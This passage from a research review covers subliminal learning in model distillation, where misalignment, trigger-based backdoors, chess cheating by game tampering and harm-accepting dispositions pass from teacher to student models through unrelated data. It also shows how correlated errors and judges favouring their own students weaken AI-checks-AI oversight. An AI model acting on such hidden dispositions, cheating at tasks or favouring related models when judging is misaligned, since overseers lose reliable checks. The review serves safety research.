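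This account also explains why transfer between models usually fails. Two models can represent a love of cats with different directions, and a direction can affect the numbers a model writes in ways specific to that model. When Blank and colleagues pushed an OLMo model towards various traits, it became worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same traits.

Liu and colleagues explain how such a shift builds up during training. They score each reply by how much more probable it is under the biased system prompt than under neutral ones:

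G = log P(reply | biased prompt) − average of log P(reply | neutral prompt)

On average, a biased teacher's own replies have a positive score (G) whenever the bias changes what it writes. A reply's score correlated only weakly with the effect of a single training step (0.05 to 0.27). But when the researchers sorted the replies into ten groups by score and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's score and the student's total shift was between 0.77 and 0.85. Penalising movement in the trait's direction during training cut the Qwen student's misaligned answers from 29.5% to 6.4%. A developer can use this defence only against a trait it already suspects.

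A more sceptical explanation is that the effect depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. Most of these studies use it. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer rose and then fell as they enlarged the add-on, and vanished when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student chose the wolf 50% of the time with the system prompt used in its training, but 13% with no system prompt, close to the original model's 9%.

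Transfer does not require LoRA, though the training settings clearly matter. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) got transfer while training all the weights of Pythia, a small model, with a higher learning rate. A large company that can afford to train all the weights may therefore not avoid the problem by doing so.

### Transfer between different base models

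The original paper's most important result for a competitor is that a Qwen student trained on numbers from GPT-4.1 did not pick up a preference for owls. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could pass traits to each other, but they share an initialisation.

Later tests mostly gave similar results. Liu and colleagues made the task easier for the student. They had each teacher write 40,000 number sequences and kept the 10,000 that were most characteristic of the trait according to the student. The table shows how often each student then named the owl.

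| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | **10.4%** | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | **6.8%** | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | **29.3%** |

Misaligned answers followed the same pattern for Qwen and Gemma. When the teacher came from the same base model, the Qwen student gave misaligned answers 45.2% of the time and the Gemma student 8.2%. No student reached 1% with a teacher from a different model.

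In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to pass on an ability. They taught a Qwen model to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated instructions. A student from the same Qwen model improved from 27.3% to 44.1% on letter counting, and to 59.8% when the team restricted the LoRA training of both teacher and student to certain layers. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised its score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

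Tang and colleagues found exceptions in a much larger set of runs with small base models. The teacher models preferred certain animals and wrote numbers. The table shows the share of students that ended with a stronger preference than every control student, and how much those students gained over their own controls.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them | Largest gain |
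|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Same initial weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Pythia models of two sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

A shared initialisation is therefore not necessary, but transfer without it was usually weak. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training so long that the student got worse at ordinary language. These models had 160 million to 1 billion weights and had not been trained as assistants, so the percentages may not carry over to commercial models.

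Transfer was more reliable when the student learned from the teacher's token probabilities. With this method, the student acquired some of the teacher's preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of this signal was fairly explicit, since the probabilities included those for animal names. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the loss, almost nothing passed from the smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

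Ordinary text may transmit traits better than numbers do. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that favourable sentiments could pass between model families through ordinary text even after filtering. Tang and colleagues note that Aden-Ali and colleagues also found transfer between families through filtered text, and that such text can carry far more meaning than numbers. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Dang, Xie and Younis in which unsafe behaviour passed between families through filtered records of AI agents at work.

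These results are consistent with the failures with numbers. Models from different companies learn from much of the same web text, so they probably share many associations between wording and subject. But the way a preference affects a model's choice of numbers is peculiar to that model.

### Hidden triggers and sampled text

A preference for owls affects a model all the time, but a backdoor, like the refusals in the "tq" experiments, appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared a backdoor with knowledge gained by training on test questions, which is broader. They fine-tuned one set of teachers on the questions and another to refuse any request that contained a trigger.

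Students from the Qwen and Gemma families then learned from either the teachers' numbers or their answers to general questions, in the form of sampled text or token probabilities. The training data contained neither the test questions nor the full trigger with its refusals. The table shows averages over four students for the trigger that passed to students most easily.

| Measure | Before training | Sampled numbers | Sampled answers | Probabilities, numbers | Probabilities, answers |
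|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on GPQA, a science test | 26.3% | 29.4% | 31.1% | 28.2% | 31.1% |
| Refusals when the trigger is present | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 57.5% |

Sampled text passed on some of the test knowledge but almost none of the backdoor. Token probabilities passed on much more of the backdoor, with refusals reaching 85.5% in one Gemma student. The successful trigger was made up of common words, like the one in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*.

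Unlikely outcomes rarely appear in sampled text, as with "carrot" in the Canberra example. If one word of the trigger raises the teacher's chance of refusing from 0.01% to 0.1%, only about three of 3,000 sampled replies to prompts with that word would be refusals, but the change would be visible in the teacher's probabilities for every such prompt.

The finding on test knowledge is weaker, because knowledge of a test is not a disposition and some of the gain did not come from the teacher's special training. The smallest Qwen student gained 3.5 points on GPQA from the trained teacher's numbers but also gained 2.0 from an ordinary teacher's, a difference of only three questions. On an easier science test, the gap between the two teachers was 8.9 points, which is more convincing. Mansurov and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once.

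Their result on backdoors may also depend on the amount of data, since each student saw only 3,000 examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students built on the same base model, trained on token probabilities from 90,000 number sequences, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and never for prompts with male names. Sampled numbers alone also passed on the backdoor, but this took 4.5 million sequences, and the rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%.

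The same team steered a teacher model to cheat at chess, which it did by tampering with the game. Student models trained on the teacher's token probabilities for number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The teacher and students again shared a base model.

### What this means for different developers

A company distilling its own models is most at risk of passing on unwanted traits through data that does not mention them, because it has the teacher's token probabilities and its teacher and student often share an initialisation. DeepSeek, for example, trained an intermediate version of R1 from the V3 base model, had it write reasoning examples, then fine-tuned the same base model on them to make the final R1. If the intermediate version had developed a tendency to cheat, removing every visible case from the examples might not have kept that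 tendency out of the final model.

The risk is probably lower when a company distils a large model into a small one, because the two normally start from different weights. But in Tang's experiments, preferences passed between models of different sizes through token probabilities, so the company should still test the small model for the teacher's known faults. It can at least inspect the internals of both models.

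A developer building on another company's open weights inherits the model's traits without any distillation. Subliminal learning adds a risk when the developer also trains on text from another model with the same base. For example, two start-ups might fine-tune the same Qwen model, and one might publish its model's mathematics solutions for the other to train on. The solutions could carry a trait that neither start-up had noticed.

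Models with the same family name can start from different weights, as the Qwen models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights do, so developers should record exactly which base model generated their training data. Using a teacher with a different base from the student's avoids the condition under which transfer is strongest, but the student can still learn traits that are visible in the teacher's text.

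A competitor that has its own base model and only API access to Claude or GPT is in the least favourable position for subliminal learning. Its base model doesn't share an initialisation with either, and the competitor normally sees only sampled text. The experiments with numbers suggest that very little would pass to its student model this way.

However, the copied data consists of reasoning, code and conversation, and the few studies that found clear transfer between model families through sampled text used ordinary language or records of agents. The alleged campaigns are also far larger than the experiments, which usually use tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). More data might increase the effect of a weak signal, or it might dilute the signal with ordinary material. Nobody has tested a student trained on that much filtered text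 from a closed frontier model, so a competitor cannot rule out hidden transfer.

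## Whether distilled models fail together

If several developers distil the same model, a fault in that model could turn up in all of theirs. Checking one company's model with another's is of little use if both make the same mistakes.

### Three kinds of dependence

A copied model can depend on its teacher in three ways. Its developer may need the teacher's outputs to give it new abilities, the two models may make the same mistakes, or they may share a harmful disposition, such as a willingness to put people at risk to reach a goal.

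Dependence on another model and shared weaknesses can occur separately. A developer that uses Claude only to write programming tasks may need Claude to keep up with competitors, but its model learns from its own attempts and can end up with different weaknesses. Two developers that never copied another model can train on the same mistaken web page, and their models can repeat its error. Models can also match in ability but not in disposition. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of a Qwen model to accept a risk of harm to people and another to avoid it. The two versions scored 74.0% and 74.5% on a broad knowledge test, but the first avoided harm in 25% of test scenarios and the second in 56%.

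### What copying does to the odds

Suppose each of three models has a certain flaw with probability 0.1. If the flaws occur independently, all three models have it with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. Now suppose two of the models are students of the third. With probability 0.5, each student copies the teacher, whether or not the teacher has the flaw. Otherwise, the student has the flaw with probability 0.1, regardless of the teacher.

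If the teacher has the flaw, each student has it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. If the teacher is sound, each student is sound with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. Therefore

P(all three flawed) = 0.1 × 0.55² ≈ 0.030

P(none flawed) = 0.9 × 0.95² ≈ 0.812

| Models with the flaw | Three independent models | A teacher and two students |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.729 | 0.812 |
| One | 0.243 | 0.106 |
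| Two | 0.027 | 0.052 |
| Three | 0.001 | 0.030 |

Each model still has a 10% chance of the flaw, but copying makes it more likely that all three have it and also more likely that all three are sound. Independent models are much safer if one sound model is enough to raise an alarm. But if a single flawed model can do the damage, copied models are safer, because copying lowers the chance of having at least one flawed model from 27% to 19%.

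Dependence also makes tests of the teacher more informative about its students. Finding the flaw in the teacher raises the probability that each student has it from 10% to 55%, and ruling it out lowers that probability to 5%.

### How often models make the same mistakes

When two language models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happened in multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards.

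| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Even unrelated models should choose the same wrong answer more often than chance, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between accurate models regardless of who made them. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

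Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random.

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure of the form

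κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In a simplified version of the measure, if two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is the excess over chance (0.09) divided by the largest possible excess (0.18), or 0.5. The full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the models' probabilities. Across 130 models, κ rose with accuracy, so more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

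Question difficulty could explain part of this. Two unrelated models might each answer 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones correctly, on a test with equal numbers of both. Each would be 70% accurate, and multiplying their overall error rates gives a 9% chance that both are wrong, but they would both be wrong 15% of the time. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) allowed for difficulty, and the correlations in the data Kim and colleagues had used shrank substantially, with some turning slightly negative.

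But researchers have to estimate how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the calculation treats the affected questions as hard and misses the shared fault. For instance, OpenAI's models seemed uncorrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, but correlated when the analysis included other companies' models.

The correlation is stronger in recent frontier models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers to 400 prompts. They converted the average correlation ρ between the errors of n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

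n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from three companies, but together they provided little more independent evidence than one judge. Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlation among the frontier models' errors, but the team measured difficulty with the weaker models, which may struggle with different questions. Wrong reference answers could also make accurate models seem to err together. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong and each model independently made mistakes on 5% of the prompts, the models' apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.33.

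Other panels give similar results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models' votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and judges beyond the fifth added almost nothing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

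### Similar answers and shared mistakes

Models also give similar answers when there is no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times, then scored how close the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with GPT-4o and 0.82 with a Qwen model, so its similarity to GPT-4o is weak evidence of distillation. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or AI-written training text as possible causes and leave the question open.

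Some of the similarity comes from answering the same request. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that among pairs of responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% had similarity scores above 0.8, the level they treated as convergence. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. In a new test with 15 models, about 80% of 750 metaphors about time compared time to a river.

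Even real similarity in meaning may not lead to shared failure. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured the similarity of 38 models in two ways and compared it with their shared wrong answers on ten other tests. One measure was closeness in meaning. The other used file compression, since two texts with common patterns take less space when compressed together:

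distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Here C is the compressed length of a text, and xy is the two texts joined. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance due only to how often each character appeared.

Model pairs with the most similar sentence patterns shared about twice as many wrong answers beyond chance as pairs with the least similar patterns (0.167 against 0.086 on a scale like κ). Similarity in meaning made almost no difference (0.141 against 0.139). A student that expresses the same ideas as its teacher may therefore make quite different mistakes. Similar sentence patterns are a somewhat better sign that two models will fail together.

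### How much of the similarity comes from distillation

These comparisons cannot separate distillation from other causes, because developers rarely disclose whose outputs they trained on. Sunbowen Lee's *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) links distillation to reduced diversity. But it treated similar answers as partial evidence of distillation, so it cannot show that distillation caused the similarity.

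Shared web text is a strong rival explanation. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) taught a Llama base model to write metaphors using examples on other subjects. The model still used one comparison most often for each of time, language, doubt and nostalgia, which it must have learned in pre-training. Adding one example of that comparison made the model use it in 48% to 92% of its answers. One example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model adopted that comparison only after five to seven copies.

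Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers could therefore bring out habits the student's base model already had, and these would look copied. But a company that collects millions of replies trains its student on far more than seven examples of the teacher's habits, so the training could also introduce new habits.

Similar training methods are another possible cause of shared errors, though Hossain and colleagues found no sign of this when they trained three small models with reinforcement learning. The average correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. Models may also converge as they improve. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to keep distillation from affecting the result, and still found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Their comparison rules out the effect of companies distilling their own models, but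 not the effect of companies copying each other.

Better evidence comes from experiments that vary only whether a model is distilled. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), a particle-physics study, trained the same student models with and without a teacher. In all 30 pairings, the distilled student repeated more of the teacher's mistakes than the student trained without one. Distillation also removed many more mistakes than it added, so a student can become more accurate while becoming less independent of its teacher.

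Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, trained teacher language models to end a list one item early about 20% of the time, an error the student models almost never made. They then compared three kinds of distillation.

| Student's training | Rise in the student's error rate |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 19 to 23 points |
| On-policy distillation, minimising D(p ‖ q) | 13 to 23 points |
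| On-policy distillation, minimising D(q ‖ p) | under 0.05 points |

As before, p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. The two on-policy methods differ because they push the student towards the error with strengths roughly proportional to

for D(p ‖ q): p − q

for D(q ‖ p): q(1 − q) × [log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q))]

If the teacher makes an error with probability p = 0.2 and the student with probability q = 0.0007, training on D(p ‖ q) pushes the student toward the error about 50 times as strongly as training on D(q ‖ p). The push from D(q ‖ p) is tiny because the student almost never makes the error. The formulas predict which method passes on the error but not how fast. In longer runs with D(q ‖ p), three of eight Qwen students did acquire it.

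People who copy a closed model usually fine-tune on its text, and this kind of fine-tuning passed on the error at about the teacher's full rate. Copiers can filter out errors they recognise, but this one is easy to miss because the teachers still wrote complete lists when set to always pick the most probable token. A tester would have to sample many answers to find it.

### Evidence on shared dispositions

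Harmful dispositions can also pass between different base models. Tang and Yen had their harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers answer the same science and reasoning questions, none of which was a harmful request. They trained students on only the correct answers, then tested the students as agents that had to choose between reaching a goal and avoiding a risk to people.

| Student | Avoided harm after harm-accepting teacher | Avoided harm after harm-avoiding teacher |
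|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Granite 4.1, 8 billion weights | 28.1% | 51.5% |

A third student, from the French company Mistral's Ministral family, shifted in the same direction. The three models had different base weights but acquired a similar disposition from one teacher, through sampled text that a competitor could buy. Their willingness to answer openly harmful requests did not follow this pattern, so a standard refusal test could miss the change.

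Divergence tokens accounted for part of the effect, as they had in the experiments with numbers. When Tang and Yen excluded these tokens, about 2% of the text, from training, the gap between the two Qwen students fell from 27.7 to 19.6 points, and the gap between the two Granite students fell from 23.5 to 9.5. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the effect. Later training on preferred answers made the students more careful, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than students of the original Qwen teacher.

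The result is less certain for commercial models, because Tang and Yen trained the teachers to have opposite dispositions and used small students. With Mistral models as teachers, the effect was weaker and the Granite students barely differed. The study is still the clearest evidence that models from several developers could acquire the same harmful disposition by copying one model, even if they shared no initialisation with it.

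### Whether to treat distilled models as independent

Distilled models may not fail independently, because models already make similar mistakes without copying each other, and distillation can add more. Later training may not remove what a student copied. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 12 models that developers had built by training R1's small students further. They correctly identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 from sentence patterns alone, even though ten had gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without any more of R1's text.

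Models that share sentence patterns do not necessarily make the same mistakes, however. A developer's own reinforcement learning rarely penalises a copied style, but it does penalise a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. It should therefore restore more independence in subjects where a program can check the result than in style or judgement, though Jang's experiment did not test this.

Students also don't reproduce their teachers exactly. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that students often make different predictions from their teachers even when they are large enough to match them. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025), distillation brought language models' reasoning closer to their teachers', but agreement stayed low. The same seems to hold for agents. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with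 a student trained on its coding sessions. The student used the same kinds of actions as Claude but shared only about a fifth of Claude's characteristic patterns of tool use.

Distilling from several teachers should make a student less likely to share any one teacher's flaws. In the earlier example, suppose the student copies each of two independent teachers with probability 0.25, instead of one teacher with probability 0.5. If one teacher has a flaw, the student has a 32.5% chance of sharing it, instead of 55%. The benefit is smaller if the teachers already share flaws, as GPT, Claude and Grok seem to.

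The case that distilled models fail together is stronger for dispositions and for errors that nobody checks, while the case that they fail independently is stronger in mathematics and programming. Coming from different companies is poor evidence that models err independently, so anyone relying on independence should measure it.

### Using one model to check another

Suppose two models each make a certain mistake 10% of the time, and the second checks the first's answers, catching the mistake unless it would make the same one. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of the answers contain an uncaught mistake. If the second model is a student that copies the first model's behavior half the time, mistakes included, and otherwise errs independently, the share rises to 5.5%.

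A model that judges answers may also favour models that resemble it. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like its own, even after the team accounted for the graded models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but 67% of a more accurate Llama model's.

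Distillation can lead a model to favor its own students when it judges them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained copies of the same students on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had these teachers compare the students' answers. When GPT-4o and Gemini judged each other's students, each gave its own student a win rate that was on average 24% to 28% above the mean of the two judges' ratings. For GPT-4o and Llama, the bias was close to zero. The bias grew with the share of the training data that came from the judge. Developers should avoid having a teacher grade its student, or at least compare its grades with those of people or an unrelated model.

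Checks can help even when they aren't fully independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), agents wrote many versions of one program. The versions often failed on the same inputs, but taking the majority result of three was still more reliable on average than using one.

It also helps to mix models of different strengths. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier and small open-weight models. Adding five small models to a panel of six frontier ones raised its effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and its majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%, so independence does not always make up for weaker judges. They recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to estimate each judge's accuracy and find shared mistakes before choosing how to combine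 the votes.

Votes are less useful for finding a shared disposition. If three models learned from the same teacher to accept a risk to people, they may approve the same dangerous plan, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Testers have to put each model in situations where the disposition would affect its choice, as Tang and Yen did. If they find a fault in a widely copied model, they should also test its known students, whichever company released them.
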